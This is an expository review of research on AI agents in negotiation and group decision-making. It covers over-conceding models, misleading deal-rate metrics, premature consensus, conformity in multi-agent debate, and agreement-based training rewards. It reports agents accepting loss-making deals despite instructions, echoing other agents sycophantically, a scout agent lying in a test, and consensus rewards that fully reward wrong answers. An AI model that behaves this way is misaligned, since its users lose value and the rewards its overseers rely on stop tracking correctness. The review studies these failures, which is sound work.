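A developer who penalises fighting in training changes only the developer's own agents. If these agents make up half the population and always play Dove, the others can still gain by playing Hawk until Hawks are 40% of the whole population, which happens when 80% of the untrained agents play Hawk. There are then as many fights as before the training, and every agent still earns 1.2. If the trained agents make up 80% of the population, all the others become Hawks and earn 2.6 each, compared with 1.6 for each trained agent.

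The trained agent does worst when others can recognise it, perhaps from its product name or its manner. They can then play Hawk against it every time, earning 4 while it earns nothing. These meetings never involve a fight, so the agent would still receive the maximum reward for avoiding fights.

The game leaves out trades, memory and reputation, all of which can make cooperation more attractive. It also treats the prize as fixed, so it fits a dispute over price better than a dispute like the example with issues X and Y.

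### Concessions in AI bargaining

How much AI agents concede depends on the model, its role and the opponent, so current evidence does not support describing them all as doves.

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had groups of three trade coloured chips. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player had private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colours. A player who valued blue chips at $0.20 could therefore gain by selling them to another who valued them at $0.90. The researchers recruited 216 people, then replayed their games with groups of language models and groups of Bayesian agents, which were programs written for this game. The Bayesian agents updated their estimates of the other players' values after each decision and proposed the trade with the best expected payoff.

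The Bayesian groups achieved 74–80% of the largest possible total gain, and the other players often rejected their proposals. In the version with three colours, GPT-4o groups achieved 62% and human groups 59%. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more than they asked for, up to five chips for one, and many of their proposals would have left them worse off. Other language models usually accepted these proposals. The models also lost possible gains by agreeing quickly, because they used up chips in early trades and then could not take better offers later.

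The researchers never mixed the three kinds of player, so a GPT-4o agent that gave too much away on its own turn received generous offers on the other agents' turns. The group's total therefore didn't show what an agent lost by giving too much away. Qian and colleagues warn that people who recognise such an agent may start bargaining harder against it. Their experiment could not test this, and both models in it (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) date from May 2024.

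In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament of 15,000 price negotiations among GPT-4.1, o3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Every buyer had a private maximum price and every seller a private minimum.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accommodating buyer. In each round it gave up an average of 67% of the gap between its last offer and its limit. At that rate, a buyer with a limit of $100 who had offered $60 would next offer about $87. The buyer that conceded least, o3, gave up 47% per round, which would make the next offer about $79. Flash's faster concessions did not bring it more agreements. Where a profitable deal was possible, it closed 86.4% of its negotiations as a buyer and captured 24.3% of the available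 gain, both the lowest figures of any buyer. The highest were o3's, at 98.0% and 47.2%.

This comparison does not prove that fast concessions lost the deals, because the models differ in many other ways and Flash also walked away sooner. Flash did reasonably well as a seller, but its opponents took advantage of its weakness as a buyer. When o3 sold to Flash, it took 88.4% of the gain, compared with 67.7% when it sold to another copy of o3. As a buyer, o3 also pushed other models into selling at a loss. When no price could suit both sides, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 below its minimum 11.5% of the time, and Flash did so 9.5% of the time.

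Understanding the other side better does not necessarily help an agent that tends to accommodate. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate car purchases with ten terms, including price, colour, warranty and delivery. In some trials, they told one side what the other cared about most. They scored each side's result from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (its ideal contract).

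When only the seller had this information, the buyer's average score rose from 0.650 to 0.719 and the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. The buyer's gain is statistically clear. The seller's loss could be due to chance, but the information did not give the seller the expected advantage. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal also rose, from 13% to 22%.

In their written reasoning, the models correctly described the other side's priorities early on, but they then moved their offers toward those priorities without asking for enough in return. When the two sides wanted different options, such as different interiors, buyers got their preference in 63–91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who gave way on the car model or the interior received almost the same price as sellers who got their own choice.

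Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to name something to concede and something to demand before each offer. This made individual offers look more like trades but did not make the final contracts more efficient. Among agents that knew each other's priorities, failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%. Sharing the priorities with both sides did raise the combined score somewhat, from 1.096 to 1.148. The researchers repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1.

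Some agents are rigid in one respect and yielding in another. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared people with four small OpenAI models in a negotiation over a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People typically settled at $230,000. When GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini each played both roles, they typically settled at the seller's minimum of $225,000, which gave the buyer the entire gain.

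Shah and colleagues measured rigidity with an index that is near 1 when a negotiator concedes in one short burst and near 0 when concessions are spread throughout the negotiation. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008 as a buyer, compared with 0.64 for human buyers, and the researchers suggest that it was over-compliant. Its offers rose steadily, but it paid the lowest price the seller could accept, which suggests that the seller was the over-compliant one. GPT-4o-mini's seller was slightly more rigid than human sellers (0.74 compared with 0.72) and still sold at its minimum. The index measures only the timing of concessions, so an agent can score like a tough negotiator and still concede all the way to its limit.

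The models also adapted poorly to their bargaining position. Given full details of the house, GPT-4o-mini still settled at $225,000 when the seller had a strong alternative and no time pressure. GPT-4.1-nano settled at $235,000 when the buyer had those advantages. Each model seems to have kept to its usual price regardless of who had the stronger position, so it would be misleading to call the first agreeable and the second tough.

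### Deal rate and the value of a deal

The deal rate is the share of negotiations that end in agreement, like the settlement rate in mediation. A high deal rate is good when the two sides have something to gain from each other. When the buyer's maximum is below the seller's minimum, every deal hurts at least one of them, so the best deal rate is zero. The deal rate also doesn't measure harm to outsiders, such as buyers when sellers agree on a price floor.

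In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate the quantity and total payment for a supply contract. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, where each model played against itself, 98.9% ended in agreement. Bad contracts and delay, which the deal rate does not measure, were more important problems than failure to agree.

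The weakest tier (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-14B) accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, despite instructions to reject such offers. The rate was 0.6% for the middle tier and zero for the strongest models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max). A simple check of each side's profit before signing would catch these losses, but they count as successes in a deal rate.

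The negotiations took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for an ideal pair. When Liang and Xu reduced the value of a deal for every round of delay, the models achieved 66.2% of the best possible value and the ideal pair achieved 96.4%. The strongest models took the most rounds (3.25) but also created the most value before any deduction for delay (98.9% of the maximum). The weakest tier took 2.75 rounds and created 91.0%. With the deduction, the two tiers were almost equal. The extra rounds are worthwhile when each takes a few seconds of computing, but perhaps not when each needs a manager's approval. Rewarding fast agreement would favour the weakest tier in either case.

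Strong models can also create value and then let the other side take most of it. As the seller, Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the gain against the other companies' strongest models. Liang and Xu found that which company developed a model was a better predictor of who would get the larger share than the model's general ability.

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) presents TERMS-Bench, a benchmark that makes it easier to tell an agent's own failures from its opponent's. Each agent negotiates against the same program, which has a hidden price limit, a degree of urgency and a bargaining stance. A language model puts the program's offers into words but cannot change them. Because the researchers know the hidden limit, they can calculate how much of the available gain the agent kept.

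They tested 13 models in 1,800 negotiations each. Apart from the much older GPT-4o-mini, every model closed more than 93% of the negotiations in which a deal could benefit both sides. The models differed much more in how much they kept, as this selection shows. A negotiation without a deal counts as zero in the last column.

| Agent | Deal rate when a deal was possible | Average share of the gain kept |
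|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53.1% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% |
| Fixed rule that concedes 30% of its remaining room with each offer | 99.9% | 38.7% |

The fixed rule, which cannot read messages, tied for the highest deal rate. Deal rate alone would therefore have given no reason to prefer Claude Opus 4.6, which kept almost twice as much for its user.

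Newer models seem able to walk away from bad deals. When no deal could benefit both sides, 12 of the 13 never agreed to one, and Qwen3.6-Plus did so in only 0.17% of cases. But they still react too strongly to tone. Every model kept less of the gain when the program's messages gave accurate hints about its stance than when they gave few hints, even though the extra information should have helped. The gap was as large as 6.3 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues report that warm messages led agents to concede too much and that pressure also disrupted their bargaining. The loss from the accurate hints was largest for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, so strong bargaining overall does not protect a model from it. It shrank for all 11 models that the researchers retested on real products with a known market price.

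An agent can use a warm tone and still insist on its user's minimum, much like the prosocial negotiators who resisted yielding in De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon's analysis. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a large competition in which people wrote the instructions for negotiating agents. Warmer agents reached deals more often. According to Shah and colleagues' summary of the competition, warmer agents were also better at creating value when the two sides could trade concessions across issues. Agents whose instructions emphasised dominance claimed more for themselves within a deal.

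### Possible causes in training

The comparisons above used finished models and did not vary how developers had rewarded them, so they show that some agents yield too much, but not that a harmony reward made them do so. Qian and colleagues call the causes of the concessions in their game "opaque". They suggest that models may have learned from cooperative dialogues in which avoiding friction was implicitly rewarded, or may make generous offers to secure quick coordination. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) similarly proposes that training on human approval makes models agreeable, which gives them a reason to concede early. This is plausible, but poor planning could produce the same concessions.

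Training experiments do show that rewards can change how firmly a model bargains. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer based on Qwen3-30B. Before training, it tended to open with an offer close to its full budget. The researchers then paid it according to the share of the possible saving it secured:

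reward = (budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

A buyer with a budget of $50, facing a seller with a cost of $30, earned 0 for paying $50, 0.5 for paying $40 and 1 for paying $30. Walking away also earned 0, so the buyer did no better by paying the full budget than by making no deal.

The buyer soon learned to open with much lower offers. These became so low that talks often deadlocked, because the seller could not go below cost. The buyer then learned to concede sensibly and persuade, and eventually captured more of the gain than models over ten times its size. The early phase is a small example of how appeasement can teach an agent to demand more. The buyer did so for as long as it worked, and the seller's firm minimum limited how far it could go.

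A penalty for deadlock does not necessarily make an agent yield if the reward also depends on the terms of the deal. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) of Intercom's AI research group trained sellers based on Google's Gemma 4 models. A seller earned between 0 and 1 for the quality of its contract and −0.3 if there was no deal, so even the worst contract scored higher than deadlock. The standard training raised the largest seller's average score by 0.078 and the smallest seller's by a statistically insignificant 0.001.

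With a higher learning rate (larger adjustments at each training step), the two largest sellers learned to open with detailed proposals. Those opening terms would have scored about 0.75 if the buyer had accepted them, and the final contracts scored about 0.13 less, so the sellers made concessions, but from a strong starting position. Tabacof and Joglekar ran each version of the training only once, so they cannot say how much the results would vary. They also object to deal rate as a measure because it "conflates agreeableness with competence".

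*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) found that a small model tended to give in after the other side rejected its opening proposal in a game about dividing items. Training it to imitate example negotiations made this worse, raising the rate of excessive concessions to 29.4%. Reinforcement learning made its concessions more selective. The firmer model also reached more agreements, with failed negotiations falling from 4.5% after imitation to 0.5%.

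Bergemann and colleagues found a different pattern when they trained two Qwen3 models. Imitating negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1 roughly doubled the share of the gain that the models captured, but lowered their deal rate. Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 then restored the deal rate but reduced that share. The researchers write that imitation taught the models to "hold out for good terms" and that reinforcement learning then taught them to "close the deal". They attribute this shift to a reward that did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal.

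Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a reward favouring agreement makes agents yield. It was a pilot study with two small models and a single training opponent. The researchers left the corrected reward, which would explicitly penalise accepting a loss, to future work.

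## Premature consensus in groups of agents

Premature consensus occurs when a group of agents settles on an answer before it has heard and weighed the evidence its members hold. Unlike agents negotiating over who gets what, these agents are working together on a question that has a right answer, such as which supplier is more reliable or why a program crashes. If they agree too quickly, they may all be wrong, and all of their users lose. This can happen without any agent yielding, because the members may agree on the wrong answer from the start.

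### How a group closes too early

Psychologists study premature consensus using group tasks called hidden profiles. In these tasks, the facts everyone holds favour a wrong option, and the group can identify the right one only by combining the facts that members hold privately. Suppose three agents have to choose between two payment services for an online shop, and every fact about the services matters equally.

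| Who knows it | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| All three agents | Cheap, quick to install, well reviewed | Nothing |
| Agent 1 only | Failed twice last month | Has not failed in a year |
| Agent 2 only | Charges a fee to leave | Free to leave |
| Agent 3 only | No help at weekends | Help at any hour |
| Score each agent can see | 3 − 1 = 2 | 1 |
| Score with all the facts | 3 − 3 = 0 | 3 |

Each agent sensibly prefers Alder, although Birch is clearly better. If the agents begin by comparing preferences, they find that they agree and may stop there. If they go on to discuss the evidence, they mostly hear what they already know, because any of the three can mention that Alder is cheap but only one can mention that it failed twice. Suppose each agent has an independent 40% chance of mentioning any fact it knows. The chance that a fact all three know comes up is then 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%,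 compared with 40% for a fact only one knows.

People also tend to repeat facts that support their own preference, and in this example every private fact counts against Alder, the option the agents prefer. Agent 1 has little reason to press the point about the failures, because one drawback does not outweigh three advantages. The failures would change the choice only when combined with the exit fee and the missing weekend help. Once the other two agents have endorsed Alder, a lone objection looks like a minor exception. This group would earn the full reward for agreement after one round.

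Garold Stasser and William Titus published the first experiment of this kind in 1985. When every member had all the information, 83% of their groups chose the best option, compared with 18% when the same information formed a hidden profile.

### Groupthink and the Abilene paradox

The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the idea of groupthink in 1972 to explain how groups agree on bad decisions, such as the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. In Janis's account, members of a close-knit group under pressure value unanimity so much that they stop examining alternatives and convince themselves that the plan is good.

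In the Abilene paradox, a group adopts a plan that none of its members believes in. The management scholar Jerry Harvey named it in 1974 after a family's long, hot drive to Abilene, Texas, for a bad meal. The family later found out that none of them had wanted to go and that each had agreed because the others seemed keen.

A secret ballot would have kept Harvey's family at home, but it would not help the three agents choosing a payment service, since all of them would honestly vote for Alder. Groupthink needs a different remedy, such as an outside critic whom the group can't easily ignore.

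Researchers still dispute groupthink theory. Janis built it from historical cases whose outcomes were already known, and laboratory tests of its claim that close-knit groups make worse decisions have had mixed results. Many later studies asked people to recall how much disagreement there had been before a decision. People who know a decision went well may remember more disagreement than there was, because they expect good decisions to come from debate. Hidden-profile experiments avoid this problem because the researchers know the right answer and control who holds which facts.

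### Benefits and costs of disagreement in human groups

If early agreement is the problem, some initial disagreement should help. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) tested this with 135 groups of three students. Each group had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But the researchers divided the facts so that each student saw three good and three bad points for the best candidate, and four good and two bad for each of the others.

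The students memorised their facts, wrote down which candidate they preferred and handed back the sheets. The researchers then used these preferences to form groups with different kinds of prior disagreement. They told every group that its members had some different facts and that one candidate was clearly the best.

| Members' preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
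|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 7% |
| Two preferred one wrong candidate, the third another wrong one | 28% |
| Each preferred a different wrong candidate | 25% |
| Two preferred the same wrong candidate, the third the best one | 65% |
| Two preferred different wrong candidates, the third the best one | 59% |
| Comparison groups in which everyone had all the facts | 100% |

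Disagreement helped even when nobody was right. Members who defend different wrong candidates have to bring up evidence, some of it about the candidate none of them chose. Groups with prior disagreement mentioned 71% of the available facts and talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 54% and 15 minutes for groups without it. One of the groups that agreed from the start mentioned no facts before choosing.

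A member who preferred the best candidate helped much more, even though this member had seen as many bad points as good ones and so could not have proved the case alone. The preference helped by keeping that candidate under discussion until the others had shared what they knew. It made almost no difference whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with each other.

The benefit of disagreement among people who were all wrong is less certain than the table might suggest. About three-quarters of those groups still chose badly, and the difference from the groups in agreement was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044). Stasser and Titus found no such benefit in 1985, although at most 15 of their 57 groups had the intended mix of preferences. More intensive discussion did not improve decisions in earlier experiments cited by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, who suspect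 that members also have to become more open to facts that contradict their preferences.

Disagreement also does harm that does not show up in a single meeting between strangers. In *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction* (2003), Carsten De Dreu and Laurie Weingart pooled studies and found that teams with more conflict about the task performed worse. The correlation was about −0.2, roughly the same as for personal conflict. A larger analysis of 116 studies by de Wit, Greer and Jehn, *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict* (2012), found almost no overall link between task conflict and performance. The link was more favourable in top management teams, in studies that measured decision quality or financial results, and when arguments about the task did not come with personal ones.

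These correlations do not prove that arguing harms teams, because a team may argue more when its work is going badly. They also include teams doing routine work, whose members may have few private facts to share. Disagreement seems most worthwhile when members hold different evidence about a question with a right answer. Agents that keep no memory of earlier sessions can't carry a grudge into the next task, but arguments still take time and computing. The turf war in Anthropic's study also shows how far a conflict between agents can escalate.

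### Hidden profiles with AI agents

Copies of the same model are especially likely to start out in agreement. In an early version of the experiment in which agents built a game together, Anthropic started 30 agents at once, and 18 of them created a code branch with the same name. If copies also interpret evidence in the same way, a team of them will often resemble the student groups that had no prior disagreement.

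Anthropic then gave hidden profiles to groups of four agents, which discussed and voted on a choice between two options in scenarios such as hiring, investing or buying property. Over 400 episodes per model, the better option won a majority about 85% of the time in groups of Mythos 5 agents and 17–36% of the time in groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly in nearly every episode.

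The single agents' success shows that the models could weigh the evidence when it was in one place. The groups failed to bring it together or to act on it. If a majority requires three of the four votes, agents voting by coin toss would give the better option a majority in 5 of 16 cases, or 31%. Groups of most tested models did little or no better than this. Mythos 5's result shows that the problem is not inherent in groups of language models, although its groups still scored about 15 percentage points below one well-informed agent.

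Instructing agents to trust each other more would help in a hidden profile, where an agent needs to take one agent's report seriously even when no other agent supports it, but it would hurt when one of the agents is lying. Another of Anthropic's tests covered the second case. A listener agent had to make decisions, such as which route to take, from the reports of four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the listener could in principle catch the liar by noticing contradictions. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

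Human institutions manage this by making trust conditional. Courts, for instance, discount testimony from people with a stake in the outcome but still protect a lone witness. AI agents have few such arrangements so far.

### Multi-agent debate

Developers often use several agents because they hope the agents will catch each other's mistakes. In multi-agent debate, a few agents first answer the same question separately. Each then reads the others' answers and reasoning and answers again, usually for several rounds. At the end, the system takes a vote or has a judge model choose. The agents normally all have the same facts, unlike group members in a hidden profile, but the group can still lose one member's correct reasoning if it agrees too soon.

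Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, examined whether agreeable agents spoil such debates. Sycophancy usually means an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter a person. They extended the term to an agent that agrees excessively with another agent, "prioritizing harmony over fulfilling its designed communication objectives". They used three main measures:

- The disagreement collapse rate covers debates that begin with the agents divided and at least one of them right. It is the share of these that do not end with every agent on the right answer.
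- The negative agreement rate shows how often an agent abandons a right answer during a disagreement.
- The sycophancy score, from 0 to 100, is another language model's rating of how far an agent echoed the others instead of reasoning for itself.

If 100 debates begin with the agents divided and at least one of them right, and 40 end with every agent on the right answer, the collapse rate is 60%. The name is slightly misleading, because an agent may still be defending the right answer at the end of some of the other 60 debates. The other two measures had a correlation of 0.90, which Yao and colleagues take as a sign that agents lose right answers by echoing others. But an agent that switches to another agent's wrong answer is likely to score badly on both measures, so some of that correlation comes from how they are defined.

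The effect on accuracy was mixed. The researchers used two models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B, and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Without a judge, pairs of agents did worse than the better of their models working alone in five of six settings, but groups of three did better in six of eight. With a judge, debate beat the single model in all 14 settings, by 0.2 to 7.7 percentage points. Part of that gain may come from the judge, which was always the Qwen model, even in debates between copies of the weaker Llama.

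The researchers then used standing instructions to give each agent one of eight personalities, from a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that puts harmony first. Two Qwen agents without such instructions answered 83.6% of a set of common-sense questions correctly. Two peacemakers did worst, at 82.0%, and the best combination of personalities reached 83.9%. On harder questions, the best and worst personality combinations for a Llama agent paired with a Qwen agent differed by 5.9 points, the largest gap in the study.

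Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers with troublemakers. The evidence against pairing two peacemakers is stronger than the evidence for mixing. When a Qwen agent debated a Llama agent on the common-sense questions, the pair did best when both were troublemakers. The researchers also chose the best-performing of dozens of combinations, some of which would have come out slightly ahead by luck.

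Agreeable agents can take longer to reach consensus. *CONSENSAGENT* (Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2025) reports that agents needed extra rounds when they reinforced each other's answers instead of examining them. This could happen if two agents answer at the same time and each adopts the other's previous answer, so that they swap positions and still disagree.

### Debate compared with working alone

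A debate gives each agent several attempts at a question, which could improve its answer even without seeing the other agents' answers. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) separated the effect of extra attempts from the effect of reading other agents' answers. They had ten copies of a small model answer difficult questions over three rounds. Between rounds, each agent in the debate condition read the answers and reasoning of the other nine, while each agent in the self-correction condition reviewed only its own previous answer. Both groups then chose a final answer by vote. In the table, agreement is the share of agents that gave the most common answer.

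| Model and questions | Agreement: self-correction | Agreement: debate | Accuracy: self-correction | Accuracy: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 73.0% | 83.5% | 61.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science and logic | 81.7% | 90.1% | 66.7% | 60.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 46.5% | 67.6% | 41.0% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science and logic | 64.0% | 79.6% | 47.7% | 45.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, mathematics | 55.2% | 42.3% | 48.3% | 20.7% |
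| Ministral-3-8B, science and logic | 84.1% | 83.5% | 65.3% | 62.0% |

For Qwen and Llama, debate raised agreement every time without raising accuracy. A developer who watched only agreement would have thought debate was working. Llama's drops in accuracy could be due to chance, but Qwen's drop on science and logic is statistically clear. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

Premature consensus does not explain the worst result in the table. When Ministral agents debated mathematics, those with a right answer abandoned it 70% of the time, yet the debating agents ended up agreeing less than agents that had only reviewed their own answers. Reading nine other arguments seems to have confused the agents more than it persuaded them.

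Bertalanič and Fortuna also report that up to 85.5% of agents adopted the previous round's most common answer. That figure counts right answers as well as wrong ones, so it does not measure bad conformity by itself. It is more useful to compare how many right answers agents lost and gained. In the same condition, Qwen agents abandoned 12.9% of their right answers and corrected 18.9% of their wrong ones. Accuracy can still stay about the same, because the two rates apply to different numbers of answers. If 60 of every 100 agents start out right, the group loses about 7.7 right answers and gains about 7.6.

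The groups often voted for a wrong answer even when at least one agent had the right one. On science and logic, at least one Llama agent was right in 69.3% of cases, while the group's vote was right in 45.0%. This gap overstates how much knowledge the vote discarded, because some agents may have been right by chance. Ten agents guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer 94% of the time, but the group would have no way to identify it.

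These results come from copies of small models without assigned roles, so they are a poor guide to how today's strongest models would do. They are still a good reason to compare any debate system with the same model working alone.

### How a slight bias becomes a consensus

A group can also magnify a slight preference that its members share. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapts a model from physics that describes how magnetic particles line up with their neighbours. For a choice between two options, the model in its simplest form is

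m(next round) = tanh[(c × m + b) / T]

Here *m* is the group's average position, from −1 (everyone chooses the first option) to +1 (everyone chooses the second). *b* is the agents' individual bias, and *c* is the total influence of the other agents' choices. *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random a language model's output is. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1.

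Suppose *b* is 0.1 and *T* is 1. If the agents answer without seeing each other's choices, about 55% choose the favoured option. With strong conformity (*c* = 2), that share rises to about 65% in the next round and about 98% by the sixth. With weak conformity (*c* = 0.5), the share never gets much above 60%. In a very large group, the tipping point is *c* / *T* = 1. In groups of three to ten agents, the change is more gradual.

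Okawa's experiments broadly followed this pattern. In one, agents assigned tasks to "Jane" or "John", with no correct answer, so any consensus reflected a bias. In another, agents recommended investments, and at low temperatures a moderate initial preference for American shares became a biased consensus within one or two rounds. Conformity varied widely between models. It was strongest in DeepSeek, while the GPT models tended slightly to move away from other agents' choices.

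Mixing different agents weakened the effect. As Okawa varied the built-in bias, the final position ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 for three copies of one model and from −0.5 to 0.2 for mixed groups. Giving agents different temperatures also reduced bias and improved performance, both in the investment task and when agents judged the quality of other models' answers. However, the formula includes only the agents' choices, not their reasons. Randomness can keep a group from getting stuck on one answer, but it will not reveal a fact that an agent has not shared.

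### Whether training on approval is the cause

Researchers often blame agents' conformity on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. They argue that people like being agreed with, so models learn to agree with people and then do the same with other agents. Bertalanič and Fortuna offer this explanation, though their experiment did not test it.

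The first step of the argument has theoretical support. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), Shapira, Benade and Procaccia show mathematically that, to a first approximation, training on preferences makes a model more inclined to endorse a user's belief when answers that endorse it receive a higher average reward than answers that don't. For example, if endorsing a mistake earns 0.6 on average and correcting it earns 0.5, training favours endorsement. The analysis covers agreement with a user, so it doesn't establish whether the habit carries over to other agents.

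*Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) tests the claim by comparing trained models with their base models, which have learned only to predict the next piece of text. Each model first answered multiple-choice questions alone. For the questions it answered correctly and confidently, it then received arguments from three other models for the same wrong answer, followed by a line saying that the three agreed. The paper's measure, yield, is the share of these questions on which the model switched to the wrong answer.

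Base models from four families (Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen) yielded at least as often as the trained versions in 10 of 12 comparisons, and more often on average. When the three arguments were presented as the model's own earlier messages, Qwen yielded 92.0% of the time before the later training and 37.9% after it. Both exceptions were Mistral models. In one, the base model yielded on 58% of questions and the trained model on 87%, although the two sets of questions differed somewhat.

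Models can therefore conform without having been trained to win approval. A base model has never been rewarded for pleasing anyone, but it has learned to continue text plausibly, and a passage in which three sources give the same answer will often continue with that answer. Kumarappan and Mujoo also found that the shift appears at nearly the same depth in Llama's network before and after the later training, which suggests that this training did not create the weakness, at least in that model.

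The comparison has important limits. The later training includes imitation of example answers as well as RLHF, and the researchers compared models only before and after all of this training. One part of it could make a model more conformist while another part reduces conformity by a larger amount. The models were small and had to answer immediately, without reasoning in writing first. The researchers also inferred each choice from the model's internal state just before it answered, rather than from its printed answer.

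### The effect of one dissenter

Kumarappan and Mujoo found that replacing one of the three wrong arguments with a correct one made a large difference to how often the trained Llama model yielded.

| How the other models' arguments arrived | Yield: three wrong | Yield: two wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| In a user's message | 75.75% | 5.25% |
| As the model's own earlier messages | 97.75% | 24.50% |
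| As the output of a tool | 97.75% | 44.25% |

The reductions range from 54 to 73 percentage points. Solomon Asch found something similar in people in the 1950s, when participants judged the length of lines after hearing others give a wrong answer. They went along with the group much less often when one other person answered correctly.

How often Llama yielded also depended on how the arguments were presented. When three of the four other models were wrong, Llama yielded on 12.75% of questions if the arguments appeared in a user's message and on 60.25% if they appeared as its own earlier messages. A developer who stores other agents' messages as the model's own may need more than one dissenter. An instruction to be sceptical of what other models say reduced yielding by 65 percentage points in the case it was written for, but by only 14 when the prompt stated the wrong answer without mentioning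 other models.

A dissenter who only disagreed and gave the right answer had 80–90% of the effect of one who made a full argument. This worked because Llama could already answer the questions correctly, so the dissenter only had to break the unanimity. In a hidden profile, no agent has enough information to find the answer at the start, and a bare objection would add none of the missing facts. Developers also can't ensure that the dissenter is right. Mistaken disagreement did help Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' student groups, but they discussed the problem afterwards, whereas Llama answered once after a fixed script.

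### What remains of the causal claim

The evidence does not support the claim that approval training is the main source of conformity between agents. Approval training may still contribute, and the exceptions among the Mistral models and the mathematical analysis of RLHF are both consistent with this. A developer who rewards agreement directly could also make a model conform more than ordinary training does. To measure the effect of approval itself, researchers would have to start with a model that already follows instructions, train one copy on people's preferences and another for the same length of time on correct answers, and then show both copies the same wrong majority.

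## Training agents on agreement itself

Researchers have already trained models with agreement as the reward, but mostly agreement among one model's answers to the same problem rather than between agents in conversation. They use this method because many problems have no answer key. If 11 of a model's 16 attempts at a problem end in the same answer, that answer is probably right, so a developer can treat it as correct and train on it. The best-known version, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), can train a model on the same problems it has to solve.

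There are two common ways to reward agreement. The majority reward is 1 if an answer matches the most common answer in the group and 0 if it doesn't. The pairwise agreement reward is the share of the other answers in the group that an answer matches. Suppose five attempts give the answers 12, 12, 12, 15 and 15. Under the majority reward, each 12 earns 1 and each 15 earns 0. Under the pairwise reward, each 12 matches two of the other four answers and earns 0.5, while each 15 matches one and earns 0.25. These rewards stay the same even if the correct answer is 15.

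### Why training settles on the most likely answer

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, prove that the majority reward drives a model toward always giving the answer it already considered most likely. The proof follows one question through training:

1. The most likely answer wins the vote, so it earns 1 and every other answer earns 0.
2. Each training step makes rewarded answers more likely. With two possible answers, a step raises the logarithm of the leading answer's probability *p* by about 2*p*(1 − *p*)², multiplied by the learning rate.
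3. That amount is positive until *p* reaches 1, so the probability keeps rising until the model gives no other answer.

This argument does not depend on which answer is correct. If the most likely answer is wrong, the model ends up always giving a wrong answer and receiving the full reward for it.

The proof simplifies real training by giving every answer its own adjustable probability, ignoring any penalty for drifting away from the original model, and assuming that the most likely answer wins every vote. In small groups of samples, the most likely answer often doesn't win. If a model gives answer A 55% of the time and answer B 45% of the time, B wins 43% of votes among three samples. A still wins more often, so training pushes the model toward A on average, but a few unlucky votes early in training could tip it toward B.

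The pairwise reward has the same effect. Suppose the model answers A 55% of the time and B, the true answer, 45% of the time. Two samples agree if both are A or both are B, which happens 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% of the time. An answer of A matches another sample 55% of the time and an answer of B only 45%, so training favours A. The table shows a simple version of this training, in which each step adds the difference between the two rewards to the log odds of A.

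| Training steps | Model answers A | Two samples agree | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 50.5% | 45% |
| 2 | 61% | 52% | 39% |
| 4 | 73% | 61% | 27% |
| 6 | 89% | 80% | 11% |
| 8 | 98% | 95% | 2% |
| Limit | 100% | 100% | 0% |

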